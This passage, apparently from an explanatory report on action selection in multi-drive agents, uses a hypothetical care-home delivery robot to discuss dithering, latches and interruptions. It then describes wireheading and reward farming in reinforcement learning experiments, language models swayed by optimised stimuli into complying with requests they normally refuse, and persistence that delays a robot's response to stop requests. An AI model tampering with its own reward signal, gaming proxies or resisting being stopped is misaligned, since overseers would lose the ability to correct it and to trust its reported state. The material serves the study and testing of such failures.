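Staying on a job for 20 minutes instead of 1 makes the robot four times as productive. Extending the stay from 1 hour to 4 gains very little and leaves each job unattended for most of a morning.

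### Why close drives cause dithering

Buridan's ass gets stuck because its hunger and thirst are exactly equal, but dithering only requires two drives to be close. One of the simplest arbiters, which always serves the strongest drive, brings them close. Marshall, Favreau-Peigné and colleagues (2015), in *Cross inhibition improves activity selection when switching incurs time costs*, consider an animal that follows this rule. If it is more hungry than thirsty, it eats until its hunger falls just below its thirst. Then it drinks until its thirst falls just below its hunger, and so on, so the two drives become nearly equal and stay that way, however far apart they started.

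This would be the best strategy if switching took no time or energy, as Alasdair Houston and colleagues had already proved for an animal trying to get as close as possible to its target levels of two nutrients. But if food and water are far apart, the animal spends much of its time walking, which reduces neither deficit. Marshall and colleagues cite experiments on various species in which animals made longer visits and switched less often when their food sources were further apart.

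Frequent switching is not always dithering. Ladd and Simpson (2025), in *Behavior choices amongst grooming, feeding and courting in Drosophila show contextual flexibility*, filmed male fruit flies that could clean dust off themselves, eat or court a female. When these drives competed, the flies alternated in short bouts instead of satisfying one drive before moving to the next. Feeding bouts averaged 13.6 seconds without competition and 3.55 seconds when all three drives competed. The chambers were less than 16 millimetres across, so the flies lost almost no time by switching, and short bouts may have been an efficient way to serve several drives. To tell whether an agent is dithering, an observer needs to know how much time it loses between activities as well as how often it switches.

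### Latches

The simplest fix is a latch, which keeps a drive in control until its need is satisfied beyond the level that triggered it. *The Impact of Durative State on Action Selection* (Bryson, 2008) describes a latch as two thresholds and one bit of memory. The delivery robot could start charging when its battery deficit reaches 0.5 and stop when it falls to 0.1. Between those levels, the bit records whether the robot is charging.

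A latch also solves the problem in the corridor. The keep-clear drive can take control when danger exceeds 0.3 and keep it until danger falls to 0.1, so the robot backs away far enough for the resident to get past. The robot still follows its original rule, which specifies when the keep-clear drive must have control but not when it must give it up.

Bryson suggests that hormones do a similar job in animals. The electrical signals that select individual movements change within milliseconds, but hormonal states last for minutes or longer, long enough to sustain a whole episode of eating or grooming. She argues that hormones are well suited to this job, which is weaker evidence than an experiment showing that animals dither without them.

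### Mutual inhibition and fatigue

Drives can also persist by suppressing each other, as in A. R. Ludlow's 1976 model, where the current activity inhibits all the others until one becomes strong enough to overcome the inhibition. Bruce Blumberg's *Action-Selection in Hamsterdam* (1994) builds on this model to control animated animals.

Let *g* be the strength of the inhibition. If the drive in control has strength *S*, a rival must exceed *g* × *S* to replace it. In the delivery robot's original situation, the strengths were 0.40 for delivering and 0.36 for keeping clear. If *g* is 1, the keep-clear drive takes over as soon as it exceeds 0.40, and small changes in the readings can make control switch back and forth. If *g* is 1.5, the keep-clear drive must exceed 0.60, so with the resident at the same distance, danger would have to rise from 0.4 to about 0.67. If *g* is 2.5, it must exceed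 1.0, which is impossible at that distance because even the maximum danger gives it a strength of only 0.9. The robot is then fixated on delivering, at least until its delivery deficit falls.

Inhibition delays switching, and Blumberg's model uses a kind of fatigue to keep that delay from lasting indefinitely. Each activity has a "level of interest" that falls while the animal is doing it and recovers afterwards. If the robot's interest in delivering fell by half, the strength of that drive would fall from 0.40 to 0.20. With *g* at 1.5, a rival would then need to exceed only 0.30, so the keep-clear drive would take over at its present strength of 0.36.

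Marshall and colleagues tested whether mutual inhibition makes an animal more efficient. In their model, each drive strengthens with its deficit, decays at a rate *k* and is inhibited by the other drive at a rate *w*. If *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the strengths of the two drives and the deficits are equal and unchanging, then

rate of change of (*v*₁ − *v*₂) = (*w* − *k*)(*v*₁ − *v*₂)

If inhibition is stronger than decay, any small difference between the drives grows, and the animal settles on one of them. If decay is stronger, the difference shrinks and the drives stay close together, which encourages switching.

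The researchers simulated many combinations of these rates, with different travel times between food and water and different chances that something would end the session early. They scored each animal on the sum of its squared deficits when the session ended. In every case, the best settings had inhibition stronger than decay. The exact strength mattered little, since all the settings in this region came within 3 per cent of the best one found. The worst settings were only about 12 per cent behind the best on average, so the benefit was modest. The model understates how much harm fixation would do over a whole day, because a neglected deficit stays the same instead of growing.

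### Feedback in a robot

Redgrave and colleagues proposed a model of the basal ganglia that includes a feedback loop strengthening whichever action is winning. Girard, Cuzin and colleagues (2003), in *A basal ganglia inspired model of action selection*, tested a version of this model on a Lego robot. The robot had to "eat" on dark tiles and "digest" on light ones before its simulated energy ran out. They compared the model with a winner-takes-all arbiter on the same robot, which selects the action with the highest salience.

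Both arbiters kept the robot alive for more than an hour in every run. With the feedback loop, the median meal lasted about 80 per cent longer, because the robot kept eating even as its need for food fell. But the winner-takes-all robot made up for its shorter meals by eating more often, and the two maintained similar energy levels.

The loop made more difference when Girard and colleagues added a resting action that used half as much energy. The robot with the loop rested for more than three times as long at a stretch as the robot without it. It took in about 18 per cent less food but kept its store fuller, at a median of 94 per cent of capacity rather than 81 per cent. In this experiment, persistence helped mainly because the robot had a good use for the time and energy it saved.

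Girard and colleagues also gave the robot a need to groom. When it was hungry and dirty on a dark tile, the winner-takes-all arbiter alternated between eating and grooming. With the loop, they could adjust how long the robot stayed with each activity. They point out that more persistence is not always better, since an animal feeding in a dangerous place should keep stopping to look for predators.

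A feedback loop can also cause fixation. In this model, a separate control circuit dampens activity across all actions. Without that circuit, a winning action could reinforce itself forever. Girard and colleagues also had to prevent the robot from starting to eat where there was no food, because the loop could have kept it there until it died. They tuned each arbiter by hand, so some of the differences between the two robots may come from the tuning.

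### How much a latch is worth

*Improved Animal-Like Maintenance of Homeostatic Goals via Flexible Latching* (Rohlfshagen and Bryson, 2010) measured how much time dithering wastes. Its simulated agents gave equal top priority to eating and drinking, then to grooming each other, and explored when no other drive was triggered. Each need had a level that fell by 0.1 at every step and triggered the corresponding drive when it was below 200. Each step of eating, for example, raised the food level by 1.1.

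Rohlfshagen and Bryson placed food and water as far apart as possible in a square world, where the longest trip took about 212 steps. They ran 15 trials for each design, each with five agents and lasting 5,000 steps. They counted only useful actions, such as eating, not preparatory ones, such as walking to food. The size of the latch is the gap between the level that triggers a drive and the level that ends it. The table shows the average number of useful actions per agent. Some totals differ by one because of rounding.

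| Latch | Eat | Drink | Groom | Explore | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 443 | 443 | 0 | 0 | 886 |
| 10 units | 452 | 452 | 0 | 0 | 903 |
| 50 units | 478 | 479 | 454 | 1,414 | 2,824 |
| 100 units | 494 | 498 | 468 | 2,037 | 3,498 |

Without a latch, an agent stopped eating as soon as its food level returned to 200. It had at most 0.9 units to spare, enough for nine steps, while the walk to water could take more than 200 steps. By the time it had drunk, it needed to eat again. A latch of 10 units gave it enough for only 100 steps, which was still too few. A latch of 100 units gave it enough for 1,000 steps, so it could satisfy both needs and have time left over.

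The agents ate about the same amount in every version. Over 5,000 steps, an agent uses 500 units of food, which takes about 455 steps of eating to replace. The latch saved time by reducing the number of trips. Without it, the agents spent more than 4,100 of their 5,000 steps on things like walking.

### Interruptions

A latch can waste time if something interrupts the agent. In Bryson's example, an agent with an ordinary latch runs out of boiled eggs when it is almost full and starts boiling more. In her group's simulations of primates, a monkey that had nearly finished grooming could spend five minutes pursuing a new partner to complete the last five seconds.

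Rohlfshagen and Bryson solved this by adding a third threshold. Their agents had a trigger level, at which a drive takes control, a stop level, at which it gives up control, and an interruption level between the two. If something interrupts an agent whose need is above the interruption level, the agent treats the need as satisfied and goes back to its list of priorities. If the need is below that level, the agent keeps trying to satisfy it. Rohlfshagen and Bryson call this a flexible latch and the ordinary kind a strict latch.

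They then interrupted the agents a fixed number of times while the agents were serving a drive. Each interruption forced an agent to leave the food, for example, and consider another source. All latches in this comparison were 100 units, and the flexible ones had an interruption level equal to the trigger level.

| Interruptions | Useful actions, strict latch | Useful actions, flexible latch |
|---|---|---|
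| 1 | 2,627 | 3,195 |
| 3 | 1,493 | 2,906 |
| 5 | 1,028 | 2,666 |

With five interruptions, agents with a strict latch groomed once on average and never explored. They did little better than the agents without a latch, which had managed 886 useful actions, but for a different reason. The agents without a latch gave up on each need too soon, while those with a strict latch kept crossing the world to finish satisfying a need that was no longer urgent.

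Raising the interruption level made the flexible latch less effective. With that level set three-quarters of the way from the trigger level to the stop level, the total with five interruptions fell from 2,666 to 1,923. At the best setting, the agent reconsiders its priorities after every interruption, so the third threshold is unnecessary. Rohlfshagen and Bryson caution that this may not hold for smaller latches or more frequent interruptions, since an agent that keeps reconsidering may start to dither again.

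In a less controlled world, where food and water were scattered at random and sources ran out, the flexible version still did better with a latch of 100 units, with 2,697 useful actions to 2,131. With a latch of 10 units, flexibility made no significant difference. All the drives in these experiments had the same thresholds, so the results do not show how to set a latch for drives as different as charging a battery and avoiding people.

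### Testing an agent that persists

None of these researchers studied how people should oversee an agent. What follows is inference from their results.

An agent with a latch can behave differently in identical situations. Suppose the delivery robot starts charging at a deficit of 0.5 and stops at 0.1, and its deficit is now 0.3. Even if the battery, the corridor and the residents are the same, the robot will be out delivering if it was recently fully charged, but still charging if its deficit recently reached 0.5.

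An inspector who restarts the robot before each test might therefore see only half of its behaviour. If the latch is off after a restart, the robot will always deliver at 0.3. The inspector could report that it never charges at that level, even though the care home would see it do so every day. With a latch on each of its three drives, the robot can be in up to eight states for the same readings. To test it properly, the inspector has to set the latches directly or bring the robot to each situation by several routes. Setting a latch is easy when it is a line of code, but an inspector may not know where to look if a neural network has learned to persist.

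A neglected drive can also look like a missing one. In Rohlfshagen and Bryson's experiment, the agents without a latch had drives to groom and explore, but never did either. Someone who watched all 75 of them would have had no reason to think these drives existed. Raising the stop level from 200 to 300 made exploring the most common useful activity, although the drives and their priorities did not change.

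Real animals show the same pattern. In Ladd and Simpson's experiments, clean male flies spent about 90 per cent of their time courting when alone with a female. Dusty, starved males with access to both food and a female never started the wing song that marks courtship. *Need-based prioritization of behavior* reports that hungrier mice spend less time with other mice and more time feeding. Artificially activating hunger neurons in well-fed mice had a similar effect. So if a robot never does something, an overseer should satisfy its other drives before concluding that it has no drive to do it.

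Tests also need to include interruptions. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) notes that evaluators normally give reasoning models, language models that work through a problem at length before answering, a fixed problem and assume that nothing changes while they work. The researchers instead cut some models off partway and changed the problem for others. This kind of test could also show whether an agent with drives abandons a task too easily or continues with one that no longer matters.

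Some failures of AI agents look like too little or too much persistence. In *BixBench3* (2026), a set of long computational biology tasks, stopping too early and getting stuck retrying the same step were each at least twice as common among the lowest-scoring attempts as among all attempts. Of the 65 highest-scoring attempts, one stopped early and none got stuck retrying. But an agent with only one goal can also give up too soon or repeat itself, so these failures are not evidence that the agents have competing drives.

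### Interrupting and stopping the agent

Interrupting an agent can change which drive wins. If staff stop the delivery robot several times during each charge and make it move to another charger, a robot with a strict latch may spend most of its day travelling between chargers. The staff might conclude that it gives too little weight to deliveries, when their own interruptions are the cause. Pausing the robot without moving it would probably do less harm, because the large losses in Rohlfshagen and Bryson's experiment came from sending agents elsewhere.

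With a flexible latch, the robot reconsiders its priorities whenever staff interrupt it, so under close supervision it may abandon tasks it would otherwise finish. To learn how it normally behaves, staff should also observe it without interrupting, for example by reading its logs.

Persistence can also delay the robot's response to a request to stop. If the engineers treat the request as one more drive, whatever prevents dithering also makes the robot harder to stop. In the mutual inhibition example, with *g* at 1.5 and the delivery drive at 0.40, a request of strength 0.50 would have no effect.

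In *Extended Ramp Goal Module*, Gaudl and Bryson (2014) describe an arbiter for video game characters that has a delay of this kind. Each drive's activation rises steadily, and the drive with the highest activation has control. Once a drive reaches its goal, it keeps control for a short extra period, and then its activation drops. If a drive becomes urgent, the arbiter multiplies its activation at every step, so it soon overtakes the others. In the example they plot, a drive becomes urgent at step 41 and gains control at step 47. They modelled the delay on the brain, where even urgent signals take a moment to spread. Six steps may not matter in a game, but a robot that moves at 1 metre per second and makes ten decisions per second would travel 60 centimetres before the urgent drive gained control.

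Engineers can have persistence without this delay. Rohlfshagen and Bryson's agents use one of Bryson's ranked plans, so a latch cannot block a drive with higher priority. If a stop request is at the top of the list, the robot responds on the next step, even while charging. The engineers could also have the stop button cut power to the wheels, which bypasses the arbiter.

The designers still have to decide what the robot does when staff release it. If the latch is still on, the robot goes back to what it was doing. Girard and colleagues mention a similar effect in which an animal breaks off its main activity, does something else for a while and then resumes. Resuming is useful if staff stopped the robot to let a trolley pass, but not if they stopped it because it was taking medicine to the wrong room.

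Clearing the latch every time can be just as bad. Gaudl and Bryson imagine a guard in a game who is putting out a warehouse fire when a thief appears. The guard chases and kills the thief, then goes back to patrolling while the warehouse burns, because the signal that triggered the firefighting has disappeared from his memory. A specification for stopping the delivery robot therefore needs to state which tasks to resume afterwards and which to drop.

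## Drive hijacking

Drive hijacking is the control of an agent through a stimulus or action that excites or satisfies one of its drives without serving that drive's purpose. It requires a gap between what the drive responds to and what the drive is for, whereas an agent can dither or fixate even when all its readings are correct. The delivery robot's charge drive is meant to keep the robot running but responds only to a battery reading, so anything that changes the reading without changing the battery's charge can steer the robot.

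| Route | What happens | Example in the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated cue | Something outside the agent excites a drive more than the drive's purpose warrants | It backs away all afternoon from a life-sized cardboard figure |
| Farming | The agent repeats a cycle that satisfies the drive each time round | It puts down and picks up the same tray, counting a delivery each time |
| Wireheading | The agent changes the need signal itself | It writes zero into the memory that holds its battery deficit |

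The word "wireheading" goes back to experiments by Olds and Milner in 1954, in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres stimulated themselves compulsively instead of seeking natural rewards such as food. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes the machine version, in which a reinforcement learning agent has an incentive to shortcut the sensor that measures its reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) separates wireheading from other ways of gaming a reward because the remedies differ. Engineers can stop the delivery robot from farming trays by specifying the reward better, for instance by counting each tray once, but to stop wireheading they need a design in which the robot cannot control its reward signal.

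### Cuckoos and other exaggerated cues

Tinbergen found that an artificial stimulus can sometimes provoke a stronger response than the natural one it resembles. For example, an oystercatcher will try to sit on a giant dummy egg rather than its own. He called such stimuli supernormal.

Some birds exploit this weakness. The common cuckoo lays a single egg in the nest of a smaller bird, such as a reed warbler, and the cuckoo chick throws out the host's eggs or young. The reed warblers then feed the lone cuckoo as often as they would feed four chicks of their own.

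Davies, Kilner and Noble (1998) investigated how the cuckoo chick manages this. They first tested whether its size was enough by replacing reed warbler broods with a single blackbird or song thrush chick, which is about as big as a cuckoo chick. The parents fed these chicks no more than they would feed a single reed warbler chick. The cuckoo chick's begging calls were a better explanation. A reed warbler chick calls about 0.3 times a second, a blackbird or thrush chick about once, a whole reed warbler brood 3.6 times and a cuckoo chick 5.6 times.

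The researchers then put a loudspeaker beside the blackbird or thrush chick. When it played the calls of a cuckoo or a reed warbler brood, the parents fed the chick as often as they would feed a cuckoo. To check whether the loudspeaker alone caused this, the researchers also played calls at ordinary reed warbler nests. The calls of one reed warbler chick had no effect there, but the calls of a cuckoo or a brood increased feeding.

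The calls of a real brood worked too, so a signal of natural strength can hijack the drive if it is out of proportion to what is in the nest. Discarding readings outside the normal range would therefore not protect a robot from this kind of deception.

The vulnerability can exist long before anything exploits it. *Host manipulation via begging call structure in the brood-parasitic shiny cowbird* describes a similar experiment with house wrens. The parents brought more food when they heard cowbird calls than when they heard wren calls of the same rate and loudness, apparently because they responded to each syllable of the cowbird's trembling call as if it were a whole wren call. Great tits, which have no history of cowbirds in their nests, responded similarly. But in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025)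 found that cuckoo calls reduced parental care in a species that cuckoos seldom use as a host.

Researchers can also use computers to search for exaggerated cues. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) describes text and images optimised until language models preferred them to the alternatives. The images look like noise to people, but models described them as showing kittens, baby pandas and smiley faces. In contrived choices, models preferred an optimised passage of text to saving a human life.

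Gioino (2026) reports in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* that models given repeated choices between several options came to pick the one with the optimised stimulus most of the time. They also became more willing to comply with requests they would normally refuse if the researchers promised further exposure. The extra compliance is more informative than the preference, because the researchers selected the inputs to produce the preference but did not optimise for compliance. Neither result establishes that the models have drives. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, told Gioino that the models might be playing a character, expressing what a helpful assistant would feel.

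### An agent that can reset its own needs

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, November 2026) tested wireheading in agents with several needs, using two small grid worlds. In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it has to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. Success earns close to 1 point if immediate and 0.1 at the time limit.

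The agent also has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need starts an episode at 0.5, on a scale from 0 (satisfied) to 1 (the maximum), and grows by a fixed amount at every step. Seeing a new view lowers the first need by 0.1, picking up an object resets the second to 0, and opening a door resets the third to 0. Let *D* be the sum of the squares of the three needs. As in Keramati and Gutkin's model, the agent's reward is the decrease in *D*, which is negative when *D* rises.

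In some runs, Metoyer added an action that set all three needs to zero. Metoyer trained the agents for 2 million steps with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO can rescale its learning signal within each batch of experience, so Metoyer trained DoorKey agents with and without this rescaling. The table shows the number of runs in which the agent succeeded in at least 90 per cent of episodes at the end of training.

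| Task | Growth of needs per step | Rescaling | Solved with the reset action | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

In DoorKey, then, the agents solved the task in 2 of 80 runs with the reset action and 71 of 80 without it.

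The problem was that agents could reset their own needs, not that they had needs. With rescaling on, agents that had only the task reward solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the slower-growing needs raised this to all 20, but letting agents reset these needs lowered it to 1, fewer than with no satisfaction signal.

### Why the needs can pay at most 0.75

This collapse is surprising because the reward from the needs has a ceiling. Suppose an episode has *T* steps and *D* ends at *F*. With a discount factor γ of at most 1, the rewards from the needs add up as they did in Keramati and Gutkin's proof, and the total is

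*D*₀ − (1 − γ)(*D*₁ + γ*D*₂ + …) − γᵀ⁻¹*F*

*D* is a sum of squares, so it is never negative, and neither is 1 − γ. The terms after *D*₀ can therefore only lower the total. The three needs each start at 0.5, so *D*₀ is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, and no sequence of actions can produce a higher total. The proof still holds with the reset action, because that action only sets the next value of *D* to zero, which *D* could already equal.

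An agent that resets its needs at the start earns the full 0.75. If the needs grow by 1/160 per step and nothing else relieves them, each reaches 0.1 after 16 steps. *D* is then 0.03, so the agent has lost 0.03. A second reset earns back exactly that 0.03, which returns the total to the 0.75 ceiling.

### A failure of learning

An agent that never solves the task can earn at most 0.75, however often it resets its needs. Metoyer compared this with what a successful agent could earn on 200 layouts of each task. The shortest solution to a typical DoorKey layout took 17 steps. An agent that reset its needs at the start, and sometimes again just before the end, but otherwise took the shortest route would earn at least 1.46 on every layout, even after discounting. The trained DoorKey agents earned about 0.7.

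Giving up the task was therefore a bad way to maximise the reward. On a smaller grid, Metoyer calculated the best possible behaviour, which used the reset action once or twice and still reached the goal. Having the reset action available improved the best score by only 0.012 to 0.048, yet it stopped PPO from learning the task.

Metoyer made the comparison on the 200 layouts after the experiments and assumed an agent that knows the whole layout. The trained agents saw only a seven-by-seven area. But agents with the same limited view usually succeeded when they had no reset action, so the view alone cannot explain the failure.

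The agents chose among their seven actions almost at random, so they did not behave much like the rats with electrodes. At the slower growth rate in DoorKey, they reset their needs on 6 to 10 per cent of steps, which is less often than chance. They picked up the key in 73 to 92 per cent of episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17 per cent. They reached the goal at least once in 79 of the 80 runs, typically early in training, but most of them never learned the task. They reached the goal and later failed in 77 runs, and had partly learned the task before losing it in only 7 of those.

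Metoyer suggests an explanation but did not test it. An agent acting at random resets its needs about once every seven steps, which keeps them low and probably earns it most of the 0.75. The agent then has little left to learn from its needs except when to reset, and the frequent small rewards may mask the rare reward for reaching the goal. Another part of the explanation is probably that the reset action lets the agent relieve its needs without moving towards the goal. Without that action, it has to pick up the key and open the door to relieve two of them, and both steps lead towards the goal.

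### Charging for the reset

Metoyer then penalized the agent for each reset. The next table covers DoorKey with needs that grew by 1/160 per step and rescaling on.

| Price per reset | Runs solved | Typical share of steps spent resetting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

A penalty of 0.1 per reset restored task performance in every run, although the agents learned more slowly than those without the reset action. Metoyer had predicted 3 successes at this penalty. The ceiling on reward from the needs helps explain the result. At 0.1 each, the penalties for eight resets outweigh all the reward the needs can provide in an episode. At 0.01, this would take more than 75 resets, and the agents typically used about 27. Metoyer did not test penalties between 0.01 and 0.1, so the point at which learning recovers is unknown.

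This remedy is simple, but it requires the designers to know which action resets the drive. They can penalize pressing a button they installed themselves, but they can't penalize the use of a loophole they haven't found.

### Farming one need while the others go unmet

Agents without the reset action sometimes farmed instead, by repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again. How often this happened in DoorKey depended on how fast the needs grew. With rescaling on, no run ended in farming when the needs grew by 1/160 per step, but 9 of 20 runs did at 1/40 and 18 of 20 did at 1/30.

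Farming did not produce a net gain either. At the fastest growth rate, 1/20, the agents lost more than 1.2 points per episode on their needs overall. They kept the need to pick things up between 0.10 and 0.33 on average, while the needs for new views and open doors stayed above 0.9. The design may have made this neglect easier, because a need cannot rise above 1 and ignoring it after it reaches that limit adds no further penalty.

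The result did not hold in KeyCorridor. Agents there picked up the key repeatedly early in training, up to 28 times per episode in the typical run at the fastest rate, but almost all of them stopped, and every run solved the task. In DoorKey, farming also disappeared when Metoyer turned rescaling off, unless a fixed bonus replaced the needs. With the bonus, agents picked up the key about 297 times per episode because the bonus had no upper limit.

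Metoyer's experiment combined the agents' three needs and the task reward into one number, which trained one learner, so the agents did not have competing drives with an arbiter between them. The experiment shows that an agent's ability to satisfy its own needs can ruin its learning even when the reward has a ceiling. It does not show whether one hijacked drive can take control from other drives that have their own learners.

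### Whether many drives protect an agent

Hijacking is a case of a wider problem called proxy failure, which John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) describe in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*. A proxy is a measure that stands in for a goal, as test scores do for education. They argue that whenever a system rewards or selects for an imperfect proxy, this creates pressure that tends to make the proxy a worse guide to the goal. For instance, teachers who need high scores may teach to the test.

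Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, reply that having many proxies is a central defence against proxy failure. In their view, hunger, thirst and the urge to mate are each a rough proxy for evolutionary fitness. The brain has separate circuits for such goals and settles conflicts between them in something like a parliament. The goals approximate fitness better in balance than when one is pursued to excess. They describe addiction and rumination as the system getting stuck on a single goal.

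While the delivery robot backs away from the cardboard figure, its delivery and battery deficits keep growing. If the false cue has a limited effect, one of the other drives eventually becomes stronger than the drive to keep clear of people, and the robot leaves. A robot with only that drive would have no reason to stop backing away.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) suggests that combining several proxies for the same goal might give a more reliable one, because averaging reduces random variation. If ten proxies have independent errors of the same size, the variance of their average is a tenth as large. But the paper proposes this as a research direction and considers only settings without an adversary. A cuckoo's calls mislead its host systematically rather than randomly, and an agent that looks for the easiest reward will tend to find the proxy with the largest error.

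Addiction is also a problem for Kurth-Nelson and colleagues' argument. People with addictions have many other drives, as did the rats that stimulated themselves instead of eating. Having diverse drives may make such states rarer, but it did not prevent them in these people or rats.

An arbiter that follows the strongest drive can select the largest error instead of averaging it out. Suppose the robot's person detector adds up everyone it sees, and a poster of a crowd raises the proximity cue from 0.9 to 3. With danger still at 0.4, the keep-clear drive has a strength of 1.2. The other two drives each multiply a deficit of at most 1 by a cue of at most 1, so neither can exceed 1. The keep-clear drive therefore keeps control until the robot stops, however flat the battery gets.

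Each added drive also adds another way for an agent to be hijacked. If each drive independently has a 1 per cent chance of a flaw that gives it total control, an agent with ten drives has a nearly 10 per cent chance of being vulnerable.

In an agent with an arbiter, wireheading could have the opposite effect from an exaggerated cue. If the robot sets its own battery deficit to zero, the charge drive weakens and the other drives take over. The robot then delivers meals efficiently until the battery dies, because the other drives do nothing to keep it charged.

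Earlier experiments on modular learners give mixed evidence on whether separate drives can contain a fault. Dulberg and colleagues' modular agents kept three needs steady when the fourth stuck at an extreme level, which suggests that they can. But in Simpkins and Isbell's experiment, multiplying one module's rewards by ten harmed an agent whose arbiter added up Q-values. This case is closer to hijacking because the inflated module still favored particular actions.

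A direct test could use Metoyer's DoorKey world. Researchers could give each need its own learner and train agents with one, three and ten needs, keeping the total reward from the needs the same. Some agents could reset only one need, while others could reset each need separately. Researchers would then have to repeat all the runs with an exaggerated cue in place of the reset, and with two arbiters, one that follows the strongest drive and one that adds up votes.

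If diversity protects an agent, agents with ten needs should suffer least when only one need is open to attack. If the number of needs open to attack matters more, agents with more needs should suffer more when all of them are open. A large difference between the arbiters would suggest that counting drives is the wrong way to judge an agent's safety.

### Detecting and limiting hijacking

An agent's own need levels are a poor guide to whether something has hijacked it. In DoorKey, Metoyer's agents with the reset action earned 0.71 to 0.74 per episode from their needs. Agents without that action earned 0.56 to 0.74 in the settings where every run succeeded. An overseer who watched only this figure would rate the failing agents at least as highly as the successful ones. Counting the doors opened would have shown the difference immediately.

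Overseers should therefore compare each drive's satisfaction with an outside measure of how well its purpose is being met. For the delivery robot, they could check the battery reading against the energy the charger has supplied, the delivery count against the meals residents received, and the danger reading against footage from a ceiling camera. The robot must not be able to alter these measures. The engineers should also avoid training it to score well on them, since John and colleagues' argument would then apply to the outside measures too.

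A limit on any one drive's influence has to apply to its control of the agent. Metoyer's needs already had a limit on their total reward, and that did not protect the task. If the engineers cap every cue at 1, the poster gives the keep-clear drive a strength of 0.40 instead of 1.2. This ties with the delivery drive, which takes over as soon as its deficit grows a little. But the cap would also limit the keep-clear drive if the crowd were real. It would be safer to let a drive that protects people keep control, and have the robot call staff if the ceiling camera shows no reduction in danger after, say, ten minutes of backing away. A fixed speed limit near people should stay in force whichever drive is in control.

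Tests should include exaggerated cues, such as posters, mannequins and recorded voices, as well as ordinary-looking cues in the wrong place. A lack of past hijackings is weak evidence of safety, since the great tits responded to cowbird calls their species had never had to deal with. Testers also need to search for cues that no person would think of. The optimised images in the Center for AI Safety's experiments changed how models behaved without lowering their scores on standard capability tests, so those tests alone would have missed the change. Tests should also repeat cues, because a single trial can miss a preference that builds up over many choices.

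## Inferring drives and priorities from behaviour

An overseer who cannot read an agent's drives from its code can still try to infer them from its behaviour. But the same record of choices fits many combinations of drives, weights and arbiters. The overseer can distinguish some of these combinations by changing the agent's situation and observing what it does. Others predict the same behaviour in every situation, so observation cannot distinguish them.

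### Two explanations of one choice

Suppose the delivery robot passes up a delivery and goes to its charger. An inspector knows that the delivery drive had a deficit of 0.5 and a cue of 0.2, which multiply to 0.10, but cannot see the readings for the charge drive. The battery may have been nearly flat and the charger barely in view, or the robot may have hardly needed charging but been right beside the charger.

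| | Strong drive, weak cue | Weak drive, strong cue |
|---|---|---|
| Battery deficit | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Charger cue | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Strength of charge drive | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Choice | Charge | Charge |
| If staff reduce the deficit by 0.2 | 0.14, charge | 0, deliver |
| If staff weaken the cue by 0.1 | 0.09, deliver | 0.16, charge |

Either change separates the two explanations, because it affects the robot's choice in opposite ways under each. But staff have to change the reading by a fixed amount, because halving the cue lowers both strengths to 0.09, and the robot then delivers under either explanation.

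The robot may also have gone to the charger because its arbiter compares only deficits and its battery deficit was 0.9, or because its arbiter compares only cues and its charger cue was 0.9. In both cases, it would keep charging after either change in the table. Testing the robot with a full battery would distinguish the two arbiters, because it would leave to make its delivery if it compares deficits but still head for the charger if it compares cues.

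### What behaviour alone cannot settle

These tests work because the inspector is choosing from a short list of arbiters. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer without such a list. They divide an agent into a reward function, which scores each action in each state, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's skill, mistakes and biases. In an agent with drives, the planner would include the arbiter.

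Even an observer who knows what the agent would do in every state cannot determine which planner and reward function produced that behaviour. Any reward function fits if the planner ignores rewards and always produces that behaviour. And if a planner *p* and a reward function *R* produce the behaviour, then so do −*R* and a planner that flips the sign of its reward function before applying *p*.

This applies to drives in the voting version of the delivery robot, which waited for the resident because waiting had the most support, at 0.54. If the engineers reversed every vote and told the arbiter to pick the action with the lowest total, the robot would still wait, even though the drive that had supported keeping clear of people would now oppose it.

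Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, the usual scientific way to choose among many, fails when inferring an agent's rewards from its behaviour. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation must contain enough information to generate the behaviour, and one with a planner that ignores rewards needs hardly any more than that. A realistic explanation must also specify where the agent goes wrong. For people, this includes how much an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes what they will pay for chocolate, and why the effect seems weaker for wine.

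Critics reply that nobody has shown the realistic account to be longer. The shortest program that generates a person's behaviour might work by representing what the person wants and how they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann present their claim that the realistic account is longer as a conjecture, supported mainly by informal arguments. Critics also point out that a strict preference for brevity would reject the reversed explanation, because its minus signs take a few extra symbols. This defence is fragile because the choice of programming language can easily change a program's length by more than that.

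People also infer each other's preferences all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation alone, about what counts as a reasonable preference or an obvious mistake. A robot's overseer often doesn't have to rely on such assumptions. If the engineers' records show that the arbiter multiplies deficits by cues, most of the planner is known, and the overseer can use the tests in the table. The argument is more worrying for trained networks, because nobody wrote down their arbiter.

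### Estimating several drives from one path

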